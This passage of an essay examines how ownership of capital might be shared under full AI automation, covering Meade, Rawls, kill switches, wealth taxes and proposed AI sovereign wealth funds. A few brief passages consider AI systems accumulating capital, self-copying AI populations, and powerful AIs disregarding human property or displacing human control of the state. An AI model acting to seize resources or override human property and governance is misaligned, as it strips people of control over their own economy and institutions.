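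AI systems can accumulate capital only if the law lets them own it or fails to stop them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies run by AIs and accepts that they might come to control a large part of the economy, but notes that people would still be able to vote and regulate. Millidge proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

Other replies concern the advantage of founders and managers. Investors now compete for a few talented people, who can demand a large stake in the company. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that AI talent can be copied, so investors would no longer have to compete for it in this way. A reader of Millidge's essay adds that owners with trustworthy AI advisers would know as much as any rival. This reply works if the advisers are loyal, but a resident who couldn't follow the accounts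 would have trouble telling whether they were.

Trammell and Patel forecast nearly the opposite. They think that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when full automation arrived, or to the heirs who saved most. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but this would end once the entrepreneurs were machines that rich families owned and passed on.

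Saving alone could have this effect in the town. Suppose all capital earns 5 per cent, the residents spend all their dividends, and each of the ten owners spends $1 million a year and reinvests the rest. After 20 years the residents still receive $40,000 each, but their share of the town's capital has fallen from 39.6 per cent to about 22 per cent. The two forecasts differ on whether old money or newcomers will win, but ordinary shareholders fall behind in both.

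A levy that collects new shares every year from every firm, including new ones, could counter either tendency. With a levy of 2.5 per cent a year and a leak of 1 per cent, the residents' holding would eventually settle at about 72 per cent. But the levy would have to reach the firms that were growing, and these might be abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to foreigners, who collect their profits as licence fees. In the model, foreign owners end up with about 70 per cent of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fees rise with automation.

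### Switching the machines off

The last arrangement in Trammell and Ho's ranking is a "kill switch" for machines, which would replace the strike that once let workers withhold what employers needed. They accept that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed switch would be immensely dangerous, and they include it mainly to show what more tangible control would involve. Trammell and Patel argue more broadly that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. When machines took over physical labour, people who wanted to stay fit went to the gym instead of back to the fields. In the same way, they think, a society could deliberately give people enough power to demand a say.

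The simplest design, a switch that lets each resident stop her own machines, would do her little good. Her 0.04 per cent share earns about $110 a day, and she would be the one to lose that money. A strike hurts an employer because the employer's machines stand idle without workers, but one robot can usually carry on when another stops. Even if all 990 residents stopped their machines together, the other owners could live comfortably on the machines still running.

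A switch gives people leverage only if it controls something that the owners' machines also need, such as the power station. Stopping it for a full day would cost the ten owners about $165,000 and the residents about $108,000. But anyone who could stop it alone could extort the whole town. A patient on a ventilator would depend on the goodwill of every neighbour with a switch, so a device meant to free residents from the power of ten owners could put them under the power of hundreds of neighbours.

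The town could require many people to act together. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to divide a secret code so that any 100 holders, for example, can reconstruct it but 99 cannot. With that threshold, ten reckless residents could do no damage. But if the council stopped payments to 50 critics, they would need 50 neighbours to join them, and each neighbour would want to know that the others were joining too. A lower threshold would help the critics but increase the danger from reckless residents.

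The owners might also buy the codes. Buying 891 of them would leave the residents with too few. At $10,000 each, that would cost $8.91 million, about 15 per cent of what the ten owners receive in a year. The town would have to ban such sales and replace the codes regularly. It would also have to inspect new machines, because owners would have a strong incentive to build some without the device.

A safer switch would pause the factories that build new robots and leave hospitals, food and water alone. A short pause would delay owners trying to expand but hardly affect residents who spend their dividends. The threat would be weak against owners who already had all the machines they wanted, and a country racing a hostile neighbour might not dare to use the switch.

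### When the same state enforces the title and the benefit

A share is an entry in a register, and it has value only while courts order companies to honour it and somebody enforces those orders. If the council controls the people who enforce them, a resident may seem to gain nothing by owning shares instead of receiving a benefit.

American law can protect shares better than it protects a government pension. In 1956 the government deported Ephram Nestor, who had lived in the United States for 43 years, because he had been a communist in the 1930s. It also stopped his old-age pension, although he and his employers had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that those payments had given him no property right in the pension. The government would have found it harder to take shares from him, since the Constitution requires it to pay compensation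 when it takes private property.

A legislature or a court can narrow this difference. The law professor Charles Reich argued in 1964 that so many people lived on government benefits, jobs and licences that the law should protect these much as it protects property. The Supreme Court partly adopted this view in 1970, when it ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The residents could demand the same protection for a basic income. It would depend on the court's willingness to resist the council, but so would the protection of their shares.

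Legal title gives owners much less protection against a ruler who ignores courts. In 1972 Idi Amin ordered most of Uganda's Asian population to leave within 90 days. Many of them owned their businesses and homes outright, but his government took over the ones they left behind.

Owning shares in several countries would spread the risk. If the residents held a tenth of their capital in each of ten towns, one council could seize only a tenth of it directly. It could still order residents to hand over what they owned elsewhere. The other towns could also freeze foreign holdings in a dispute, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

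If AI systems enforced property rights, those rights would depend on their cooperation too. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that shares will be worth something to people only if AIs find it in their interest to work within existing laws. It compares people to pensioners, whom workers support through taxes because the workers would be worse off as outlaws or emigrants. A reader replies that groups seem to have rarely, if ever, kept their political power after losing all their economic power. A reader of Millidge's essay asks why a very powerful AI that disliked the results of capitalism would respect human property at all.

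If the machines instead obeyed the ten owners, the residents' best hope might be that the owners needed a register to settle disputes among themselves. Trammell and Ho similarly describe taxation as rich citizens paying for a legal system that makes the cheats among them pay too. But the ten owners could easily delete the other 990 names and still have a register for themselves.

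## Keeping ownership spread: property-owning democracy

The ten owners could delete their neighbours' names only because they already controlled so much of the town. Supporters of property-owning democracy want laws that stop anyone from gaining that much control. These laws would spread private ownership of capital widely and keep spreading it in every generation.

The British economist James Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, recommended spreading property ownership as an answer to automation. He asked what most people would live on if output per hour became enormous and nearly all of it went to a few owners. He thought this was a harder question than the one most people discussing automation asked at the time, which was how everyone would fill their leisure once an hour or two of work a day was enough.

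Meade had studied a poor country's version of the problem in Mauritius. Sugar made up 99 per cent of the island's exports, and rich estate owners held most of the best land. The population was growing by 3 per cent a year, so workers were plentiful and land was scarce. Wages reflect how scarce labour is, but workers also need them to live on. Where there are far more workers than the land can use, the wage at which everyone can find useful work may be close to zero, and almost all the income then goes to a few "sugar barons". Meade feared that automation would turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", where people whom industry no longer needed became butlers and kitchen maids to multimillionaires. The residents of the hypothetical town could not get even those jobs, because machines would do domestic work too.

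A short formula in Meade's lectures gives the share of all personal income that goes to the richest group:

i = p(1 − q) + lq

Meade estimated that the richest 5 per cent of Britons in 1959 received 66 per cent of income from property and 17 per cent of earnings. If labour earned 85 per cent of all income, this group received 24 per cent of the total. Even if the ownership of property stayed the same, the group's share would rise to 29 per cent if automation cut labour's share to 75 per cent, and to 66 per cent if labour's share fell to zero.

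Meade considered several remedies. A high minimum wage would help workers who kept their jobs, but it would push others into worse-paid work or unemployment. Taxing the rich to pay for benefits would be better, because employers could still hire people cheaply while the state made up their incomes. But it would leave the ownership of property unchanged, and Meade thought property mattered apart from the income it brought. A man of property, he wrote, can "snap his fingers at those on whom he must rely", because he can live on his capital for a while. People without property need an uninterrupted income from an employer or a public authority. Meade had therefore noticed, decades before Pettit, that either a private employer or the state can become their master.

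He hoped that if everyone owned a similar amount, automation would make work largely a matter of choice. Unpleasant jobs would have to pay very well. Actors and painters could work for people of their own income and status instead of flattering rich patrons.

### Why Rawls rejected the welfare state

Meade borrowed the name "property-owning democracy" from British Conservatives. *O que é democracia de cidadãos-proprietários?* (Tomé, 2025), a Portuguese-language history of the idea, traces the name to the Conservative politician Noel Skelton, who in 1923 offered wider ownership as an alternative to socialism. Margaret Thatcher later used the idea to promote the sale of public housing and of shares in state industries. Conservatives mainly wanted more people to own property, while Meade and his allies in the Labour Party also wanted to prevent anyone from owning too much.

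The American philosopher John Rawls took the name "property-owning democracy" from Meade, along with a plan for taxing inheritances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. He thinks they would put equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second, and then allow only the inequalities that do most for the worst off. Many readers wrongly assumed that a generous welfare state would satisfy these principles. The mistake was easy to make because Rawls gave property-owning democracy only 9 pages out of 514, according to Williamson and O'Neill (2009) in *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice*. He corrected it in his last book on the subject, in 2001. In *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, O'Neill considers Rawls's hostility to the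 capitalist welfare state perhaps the most striking feature of the revised theory.

Rawls objected that a welfare state lets a small class have "a near monopoly of the means of production" (quoted in *A property-owning democracy*, 2010). That class can then control the economy and, indirectly, politics. In his later work, Rawls rests the argument mainly on political liberty, which he thinks people must be able to use on roughly equal terms. Because he ranks liberty above living standards, a larger welfare payment cannot make up for losing political liberty. By this reasoning, raising the basic income from $40,000 a year to $400,000 would not make the town just if the ten owners still decided what the council could do.

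He also contrasts the two systems by timing. A welfare state tops up low incomes at the end of each period, whereas a property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills at the beginning, so that citizens can "manage their own affairs". A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews admits to not understanding this distinction, since the end of one period is the beginning of the next, and a wealth tax takes money that people have already accumulated, just as income tax does.

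The reviewer is right that both systems need taxes every year, but the effects differ when the taxes stop, and that difference matters to a republican. If the town's council fails to collect its tax for a year, a resident who lives on the basic income has nothing to live on. A resident who owns shares still gets her dividends, and the large holdings grow a little faster than they should. A property-owning democracy therefore breaks down slowly, which gives its citizens time to repair it but also means they may not notice the problem.

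### What the laws would have to do

White defines a property-owning democracy as a market economy with large-scale private ownership, institutions that significantly limit inequality in both capital and skills, and a public sector big enough to help. Governments would first have to get capital to people who have none. They could give grants or shares, and Meade also suggests investment trusts that pool small savings, schemes that give employees a stake in their firm, and letting public housing tenants buy their homes by instalments. Owning capital makes people less dependent, but it does much less to reduce unequal power if a few people still own most of the capital.

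Education reduces dependency too, as long as employers want what people have learned. It was also the form of capital that rich countries had spread most widely. Meade cited figures showing that the cost of educating the American population made up 40 per cent of the country's total capital in 1957, with education counted as capital alongside buildings and machines. He warned that more education could make property less equal if universities chose students purely on ability, because the most able would then earn and accumulate the most.

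Taxes on large fortunes deal with unequal power. Meade favoured a yearly tax on wealth, with higher rates for bigger holdings, because it would discourage risky investment less than a tax on the income from property. For inheritances he compared four ways of setting the rate:

| What the tax rate depends on | How a rich parent can reduce the tax |
| --- | --- |
| The size of the whole estate | Splitting the estate makes no difference |
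| The size of each bequest | Leave it to many people, even rich ones |
| The bequest plus what the heir already owns | Leave it to many people who own little |
| Everything the heir has ever received in gifts and bequests | Leave it to many people who have received little |

In Meade's example of the second method, a fortune of £1 million might be taxed at 80 per cent, or £800,000, if it were left to one heir, but at only 6 per cent, or £60,000, if it were split equally among a hundred people. The tax would work even if it raised little money, because it would persuade rich people to spread their property themselves. Governments would have to tax gifts between living people in the same way, or parents would hand everything over before they died.

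Rawls adopted the last method, which Meade thought probably did the least harm to incentives because it does not penalise heirs for what they have earned. Full automation weakens that argument, because when nobody earns anything, heirs who already own a lot have mostly inherited it or grown it from what they inherited. The third method, which Meade thought would equalise property more, then looks better.

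The remaining laws keep money out of politics. Williamson and O'Neill list public funding for parties, limits on campaign money and public forums for debate. These measures limit unchecked power, because laws restrain rich people only while citizens share control of those laws, and citizens lose that control if a few owners can buy elections. But campaign rules can't stop owners from threatening to invest elsewhere, so the rules work better when no owner has enough capital for the threat to matter.

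### Thomas's republican defence

In *Republic of Equals*, the philosopher Alan Thomas combines Rawls's theory of justice with Pettit's theory of freedom. He argues that when every citizen has access to capital, it becomes structurally impossible for one person to dominate another in the market. His policies include grants to individuals, state-run investment funds, and shares that people can trade publicly.

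The claim is convincing about employers, since nobody with a decent income from capital has to put up with a bully at work, but it is too strong about markets in general. Suppose the town's 1,000 adults own equal shares in its only water company. The company's managers could still cut off a resident's water, even though no single shareholder could. Residents would need the law requiring essential suppliers to serve everyone just as much as they did when ten people owned the company.

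Thomas also thinks Rawls relies too heavily on campaign rules. Rich people will find ways round them, so the law has to limit inequality itself, and courts must protect that limit from elected politicians. Otherwise a majority of rich and middle-class voters could take what the poorest citizens own, and Thomas counts that power as domination. According to Williamson and O'Neill, he would have the constitution guarantee roughly equal political influence and let legislators choose the institutions that provide it.

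The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that judges and a majority could also combine against the poor, which is Simpson's problem again. Lovett and Pettit answer that people who merely could act together do not yet have a power. This answer helps republicans in general but weakens Thomas's argument for bringing in judges. The reviewer adds that some sceptics think courts tend to favour the rich. Constitutional protection may still be worth having in the town, where courts could at least check whether the council had collected a wealth tax the constitution required.

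### Why one equal division does not last

Suppose the town divides all the firms' shares equally. Each of the 1,000 adults then owns $2 million in shares and receives $100,000 a year in dividends. If ten of them reinvest everything at 5 per cent while the rest spend their dividends, those ten and their heirs will own more than half of the shares after 95 years, without anyone cheating or making a bad investment.

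Unequal returns have the same effect even when people are equally thrifty. If two people start with equal holdings and reinvest everything, after 50 years the one who earns 7 per cent a year will have about 2.6 times as much as the one who earns 5 per cent, and after 100 years about 6.6 times as much. The rich did earn higher returns in Britain in 1959, when the richest 5 per cent owned 75 per cent of personal wealth but received 92 per cent of the income from it. Meade put this down partly to better advice and partly to their ability to spread bigger risks.

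If this were all that happened, a few families would have owned everything centuries ago. Meade's explanation of why they have not starts from the rate at which a person's holding grows:

growth rate = S(E + VK) / K

K is the size of the holding, V is the return on it, E is the owner's earnings and S is the fraction of income saved. If two people each earn $50,000 a year, save a tenth of their income and get a 5 per cent return, the one who owns $100,000 saves $5,500, so her holding grows by 5.5 per cent. The other owns $1 million and saves $10,000, so his grows by only 1 per cent. Saving from wages lets the smaller holding catch up in proportion to the larger one.

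Without the wages, both holdings grow by 0.5 per cent a year, and he stays ten times as rich as she is. But if he gets a 7 per cent return and saves half of it, as a richer man easily might, his holding grows by 3.5 per cent a year. After 50 years he is more than 40 times as rich as she is.

Trammell and Patel describe a second brake, which also depends on labour. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, when rich people accumulated capital, each new piece earned less, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Workers, meanwhile, became scarcer and better paid. In a fully automated economy, new robots need no extra workers, so capital can keep multiplying without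 losing much of its value.

Even if everyone saved the same fraction and got the same return, income inequality would, by one estimate, settle at around 0.95 on the Gini scale, where the maximum is 1. Differences in saving and returns would push it higher. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Wasteful heirs and large families would continue to break up fortunes. Meade points out that marriage would also steadily mix large fortunes with small ones if people chose partners at random, since the richest family's children must marry people who have inherited less. In practice, though, the rich mostly marry the rich. Meade also wanted tax rules that encouraged high earners to have more children, partly on eugenic grounds, but his reasons would no longer apply once nobody earned anything. Trammell and Patel expect families to rely more on trusts that stop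 heirs from spending the capital, because in an automated economy an heir who spent it could not earn it back.

Taxes would therefore have to do what wages used to do. To keep the 7 per cent holding from pulling away from the 5 per cent one, a government would have to take just under 2 per cent of it every year. If it taxed only inheritances, once every 30 years, it would have to take about 43 per cent. Some countries have charged such rates. But Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent, which would put savers much further ahead of spenders. If capital earned 30 per cent a year, the government would have to take about 23 per cent of the biggest holdings every year to stop them outgrowing those of people who spent their dividends.

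Trammell and Patel suggest that a government could reduce this difference by making very rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, and perhaps by forbidding everyone else to spend more than a maximum fraction. The second rule would stop people from using up the capital that they and their children must live on, but it would also bring back the drawbacks of shares that nobody can sell.

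### Criticisms of the forecast

Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital and that governments will keep enforcing their property rights. A critic who commented on their essay doubts both assumptions. The critic expects AI systems to end up with the capital, for the reasons Millidge gives, and people to lose control of the state as machines replace its officials and soldiers. Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to cause destruction might keep ordinary people powerful. The critic answers that biological weapons endanger people much more than a state that runs on machines, and that a government threatened in this way would have a reason to want fewer people.

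These are serious criticisms of the essay as a prediction, but they do not show that the equal division would last. If the critic is right, ordinary owners fall behind machines rather than behind rich families.

The forecast could be too gloomy if AI gave small savers access to the same investments as billionaires. Trammell and Patel accept that this might happen, since AI could make it cheaper to pool small savings and to value private companies. Returns would then differ less, though people would still save different amounts.

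After a reader objected, Trammell and Patel conceded that a consumption tax could also limit inequality in after-tax income, though it would leave ownership concentrated.

A sceptic could also ask why anyone with a comfortable income should care if somebody else owns a galaxy. Pettit would object only if that wealth could buy power over people here. Property-owning democrats assume that it usually can, and that assumption is safer the more directly people depend on the property to live.

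### When education stops paying

Rawls and Meade both counted on education to spread earning power. Under full automation, even a medical degree would bring in little or no income, and skills, the most widely shared kind of capital, would lose their market value. Governments would have to replace them with shares or other property. These are much harder to spread, because existing owners would have to give up part of what they own, which paying taxes for schools does not require.

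Schools would still matter for the other two conditions. Citizens who can read a company's accounts or a tax bill are harder to cheat, and the reviewer of Thomas's book thinks good public education makes poorer citizens less open to manipulation by the rich. Meade also valued education because it makes a fuller life possible. But none of these benefits provides an income, so education could support a property-owning democracy in an automated town but could not give citizens the property they would need.

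### Whether AI companies are too big to divide

Nobody could usefully divide a data centre into a thousand parts the way Harrington could imagine dividing England into farms. Much of a technology company's value also lies in patents, software and data. Nemirovsky (2024), in *Technology, Inequality and the Democratizing of Innovation*, points out that seven technology companies make up about 30 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Such companies use patents and copyrights to collect income from other firms, which do most of the manufacturing and employ most of the people.

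A government can spread ownership of a company without breaking it up, so a thousand people could each own a thousandth of a data centre. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, or taxing them more heavily while they stay private. Nemirovsky would go further and reduce what the companies can keep to themselves, through more support for open-source software and a tax on the digital equivalent of land.

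Dividing ownership still leaves someone in charge of the capital. Meade expected specialists in investment trusts to choose investments on behalf of "the man in the street", and those specialists would control his shareholder votes as well as his money. Trammell and Patel point out that if large funds earn more than small ones, everyone could gain by handing their capital to a few managers in exchange for a promised share of the returns. The residents would then be richer, but they would depend on the managers to keep that promise, as they depended on the ten owners to keep sending gifts. The residents might reasonably accept a lower return to keep several competing funds that they could leave at any time.

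### Capital that moves abroad

When Meade gave his lectures in Stockholm, Sweden had progressive taxes on capital gains, personal wealth, gifts and inheritances. He begged British readers not to tell him, "It can't be done." Sweden had shown that such taxes were possible, but by 2007 it had abolished those on gifts, inheritances and wealth, partly because it feared that owners would move their money elsewhere.

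Automation would make it easier for capital to leave a country that taxes it. Capital today has to go where there are workers who can use it, whereas a robot factory could run almost anywhere. Faster growth would also let capital shift between countries sooner. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she then puts all her profits into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, and in less than a year at 100 per cent. Taxing land avoids the problem because land can't be moved, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

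A government can respond by taxing owners according to where they live instead of where their machines are, since people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. The government then needs to know what its residents own abroad. The United States showed in 2010 that a powerful country can find this out, when it threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel worry that this would not work forever. Tax havens are weak today because they have few people, but in an automated world the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

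Capital flight does less damage to a property-owning democracy than to a basic income, because residents keep receiving dividends when a firm moves. The town loses its means of keeping ownership spread, but its residents would have some years to reach an agreement with other towns before that loss became dangerous.

### Who would pass the taxes, and when

The most serious difficulty is political, because a country most needs taxes on large fortunes when a few people are already rich enough to block them. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time governments see the need for large-scale redistribution, the owners of AI may be able to avoid meaningful taxation and everyone else may be too weak to insist on it.

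Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about a country that stays democratic. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work and start businesses, and full automation would remove that reason. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Heavy taxes might therefore be more popular than they are today, though that would matter only if votes still affected policy.

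The size at which fortunes start being taxed also matters. If the town taxes holdings once they reach five times the average, the people who object will have five times as much to spend on a campaign as their neighbours. If it waits until someone owns a thousand times the average, it will face someone who could buy the newspaper, the funds and perhaps the engineers. A property-owning democracy has some chance of defending itself because it never lets its opponents become so much richer than everyone else. A country that starts with ten owners lacks this advantage because it must break up fortunes that already exist.

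This is the best argument for acting while workers can still strike and governments still depend on their taxes. Governments can also bargain with things that companies want. In one of Huang and Manning's examples, a trucking company gives up some of its shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and some of those shares go to the drivers it replaces. Once the lorries are on the road, the company has much less reason to agree to such a deal.

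Acting early may also do less economic harm. Trammell and Patel argue that taxing capital under full automation would lower the growth rate, because capital accumulation would drive growth. Today growth depends mainly on labour-saving technology, so the same tax does less harm, though it still does some. If automation stalls, a country that taxed capital heavily might have less investment and lower wages for nothing.

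Meade, however, did not think the case for spreading property depended on automation. Property in Britain was already very unequally distributed when nearly everyone had work, and spreading it would have given people with little property more security even without automation.

Some of the early measures Huang and Manning propose would help people only for a while. Training people to use AI helps them only while someone will pay for the work they do with it, and a small AI-powered business would have trouble competing once large firms had the same software and more machines. Huang and Manning answer that people who no longer work could still own a share of AI assets. Those shares are the part to start with, because they take the longest to build up and are the only part people could still live on after their work had lost its value.

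Even with early action, voters could later forget what a tax was for and repeal it, and ownership would then start to become unequal. Meade wanted the state to own some of the country's capital rather than relying on private ownership alone.

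## Owning the AI economy in common

Meade wanted public and private ownership side by side. Radical republicans, who combine the republican idea of freedom with socialist ideas about property, think the public should own most of what people's livelihoods depend on. They draw on Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, who wrote that a man who must obey "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave. Sidney did not apply this to his own servants, whom he claimed the right to dismiss at will. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* recounts how the Knights of Labor, a nineteenth-century federation of American workers, used Sidney's words against employers. The socialist leader Eugene Debs later concluded that workers would be free only when the means of production were common property.

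### Whether private owners always dominate

Cordelli (2025), in *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, sets out the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's version of the argument. People who own no land, tools or machines have to work for somebody who does, so the owners control their labour. A capitalist has this control even if he pays well and never exploits anyone, just as a slaveowner has control over his slaves even if he never uses the whip. Changing employers doesn't help much. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* quotes the writer Ivor Southwood, who compares such a worker to a prisoner whose jailer tosses him "a bunch of keys to identical cells".

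The same paper explains why wider share ownership would not be enough. Workers who own a small part of their firm receive dividends, but their managers can still order them around, and if the firm fails they lose their savings along with their jobs. The paper recommends public ownership instead, with many self-managing workplaces following broad instructions from voters, and a guaranteed income and services for everyone.

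Full automation removes about half of this argument. The ten owners of the hypothetical town control nobody's labour, because they hire nobody. But *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* defines economic freedom so that people can lack it without having an employer. They lack it if they depend on the arbitrary will of others for what they need to live as civic equals, as the other 990 adults plainly do. It is much less clear that they would if all 1,000 owned equal shares in dozens of competing firms.

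The republican Pettit wrote in 2006 that there need be "nothing inimical to republican freedom" in private property (quoted in Kandiyali 2022, *Should socialists be republicans?*). He compares a property system that grows out of countless separate decisions to the natural environment. In his view, such a system may leave some people with fewer options than others, and they may have good grounds for complaint, but it doesn't dominate them because nobody directs it. Kandiyali, who writes as a socialist, agrees that workers without property are forced to sell their labour, but he thinks republican theory isn't needed to condemn this because Berlin's view of freedom condemns it too.

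Radical republicans therefore seem right about the ten owners and probably wrong about a thousand equal ones. They could reply that a thousand owners won't stay equal without permanent heavy taxes, whereas no family can accumulate a larger share of what everyone owns in common.

Cordelli rejects the radical republicans' argument but also wants more than a property-owning democracy. Owning machines gives people little power, Cordelli argues, unless investors expect the machines to make a profit. In 2019 investors valued the ride-hailing company Lyft at $15 billion, although it was losing money and did not own its cars. What gets built therefore depends on what private investors expect to be profitable, and citizens live in a society they cannot recognise as their own work. Cordelli calls this alienation rather than domination, and proposes democratic planning of investment as the remedy. Distributing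 shares more widely would not solve the problem, because many small investors seeking profit would still leave society's future to the market.

This argument suits an automated economy better than the argument about labour. Once everyone in the town has an income, the biggest decision left is what the machines should build next. But a republican has reason to be wary of settling everything by vote. A resident who wants robots for a restaurant could try many private investors, but under common ownership might have only one planning committee to ask. The town could reduce this danger by letting every resident use some of the machines without permission.

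### Whether Rawls's principles require socialism

Rawls thought that either a property-owning democracy or liberal socialism could satisfy his principles of justice, and that a country should choose between them based on its history. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the firms, but the firms compete in markets, their workers may choose the managers, and everyone keeps the usual political rights. Rawls counted personal property among the basic liberties but not private ownership of the means of production, so supporters of either system can't settle the choice by appealing to a basic right.

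In *John Rawls: Reticent Socialist* (2017), the philosopher William Edmundson argues that Rawls should have chosen socialism over property-owning democracy. Rawls wanted citizens to be confident, generation after generation, that nobody's wealth would buy extra political influence. In a property-owning democracy, the largest firms stay in private hands, and legislators have to keep taxing the people best placed to resist. If the public owned those firms, the private fortunes most able to buy political influence would not exist.

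Thomas would answer that the constitution should limit inequality and firms should stay in private hands. A more basic objection is that public ownership transfers the power of big firms to the government rather than abolishing it. For example, a government that owns the town's newspaper already has the influence that a private citizen would have to buy. Edmundson's case is strongest where a few firms are so large that any private owner would be a threat, as AI firms might be. How safe public ownership of those firms would be depends on who collects the income and who casts the votes.

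### Meade's shares without management

After the Second World War, Britain nationalised coal, the railways and other industries and compensated their owners with government bonds. Meade pointed out that this left the state managing the industries while the former owners kept much of the income. Suppose the town council bought all the firms for $2 billion with bonds that paid 5 per cent. The interest would be $100 million a year, which is everything the firms earn, so the residents would receive nothing even though the council ran the whole economy.

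Meade wanted the opposite, which he later called "topsy-turvy nationalisation". The state would use taxes and budget surpluses to acquire shares, leave private managers in charge, and pay every citizen an income from the dividends. It could hold shares without votes, or hold them through private investment trusts. If the council held 40 per cent of the town's shares this way, it could pay each adult $40,000 a year and still have no power to tell a firm whom to serve. But whoever held the votes could keep the profits in the firms, so a public shareholder without votes would need a law requiring the firms to pay them out.

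Norway's oil fund has a say in the companies it invests in but doesn't control them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. The fund votes its shares and publishes how it voted, but it invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any company. Norwegians therefore don't depend on firms that their own government runs. The government spends the fund's returns through its budget instead of sending cheques to citizens.

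### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, would create a fund with much more power. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations.

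Each company would pay a tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to create another 100 million for the fund, which would then own half the company. Every existing shareholder's portion would halve, but the company would lose no money. The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Whenever the company later issued shares, for example to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so the public's stake would not be diluted as other shareholders' stakes would. Companies with other kinds of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, which is very little time for a firm the size of Google. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still owe the tax if its managers or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

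A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as its shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any ordinary resolution and pass one with the support of a single other shareholder. The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals even if doing so reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

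The President would appoint the seven commissioners for five years, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it would control every stage. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but four would still be a majority. Citizens would have no direct vote on anything. The President could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That limit may protect them less than it seems to, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents in disputes over such limits since 2020.

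The bill would not guarantee citizens a payment either. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would have to approve the money and decide how to divide it, so the payments would depend on yearly politics as much as Alaska's dividend does. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5 per cent would be enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year at first. Paying everyone $40,000 a year would take a fund about 39 times as large.

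Even $1,000 a person might be hard to pay in cash. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 per cent of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person. The commission could demand bigger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

The bill is far from becoming law. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as S. 4825, with one sponsor. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and it had gone no further by August. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) considered it unlikely to pass under Republican control. If it is not enacted, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

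### Funds that companies or governments could bargain for

OpenAI has proposed a gentler version. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes its plan for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would "work together" to decide how to fund it, so the companies would help set their own contribution. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

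Sam Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). On the valuation that Sanders's office uses, 5 per cent of the companies his bill covers would be worth about $700 billion and could pay each American roughly $100 a year. Zuckerman suspects that a fund holding such shares might mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition. They would gain by giving up 5 per cent if it made the government reluctant to pass a rule that would cost them 10 per cent.

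The Labour MP Liam Byrne wants the British public to receive a share of AI companies' profits in return for things the companies need. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would gain whenever public money, infrastructure or data helped to create private value. Electricity is the most obvious thing Britain could offer. Byrne reports that firms such as Microsoft are being offered grid connections as late as 2033, so a company might give up a lot to be connected sooner. LabourList (2026) carries a similar proposal for a National Data Wealth Fund, under which Britain would license public data for royalties or shares instead of selling it.

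These bargains don't require a government to take anything by force, and a company that signs one has less reason to fight it. But the government has less bargaining power once it has connected the data centre or handed over the data, so it would do better to ask for shares at the start than for a promise of yearly payments.

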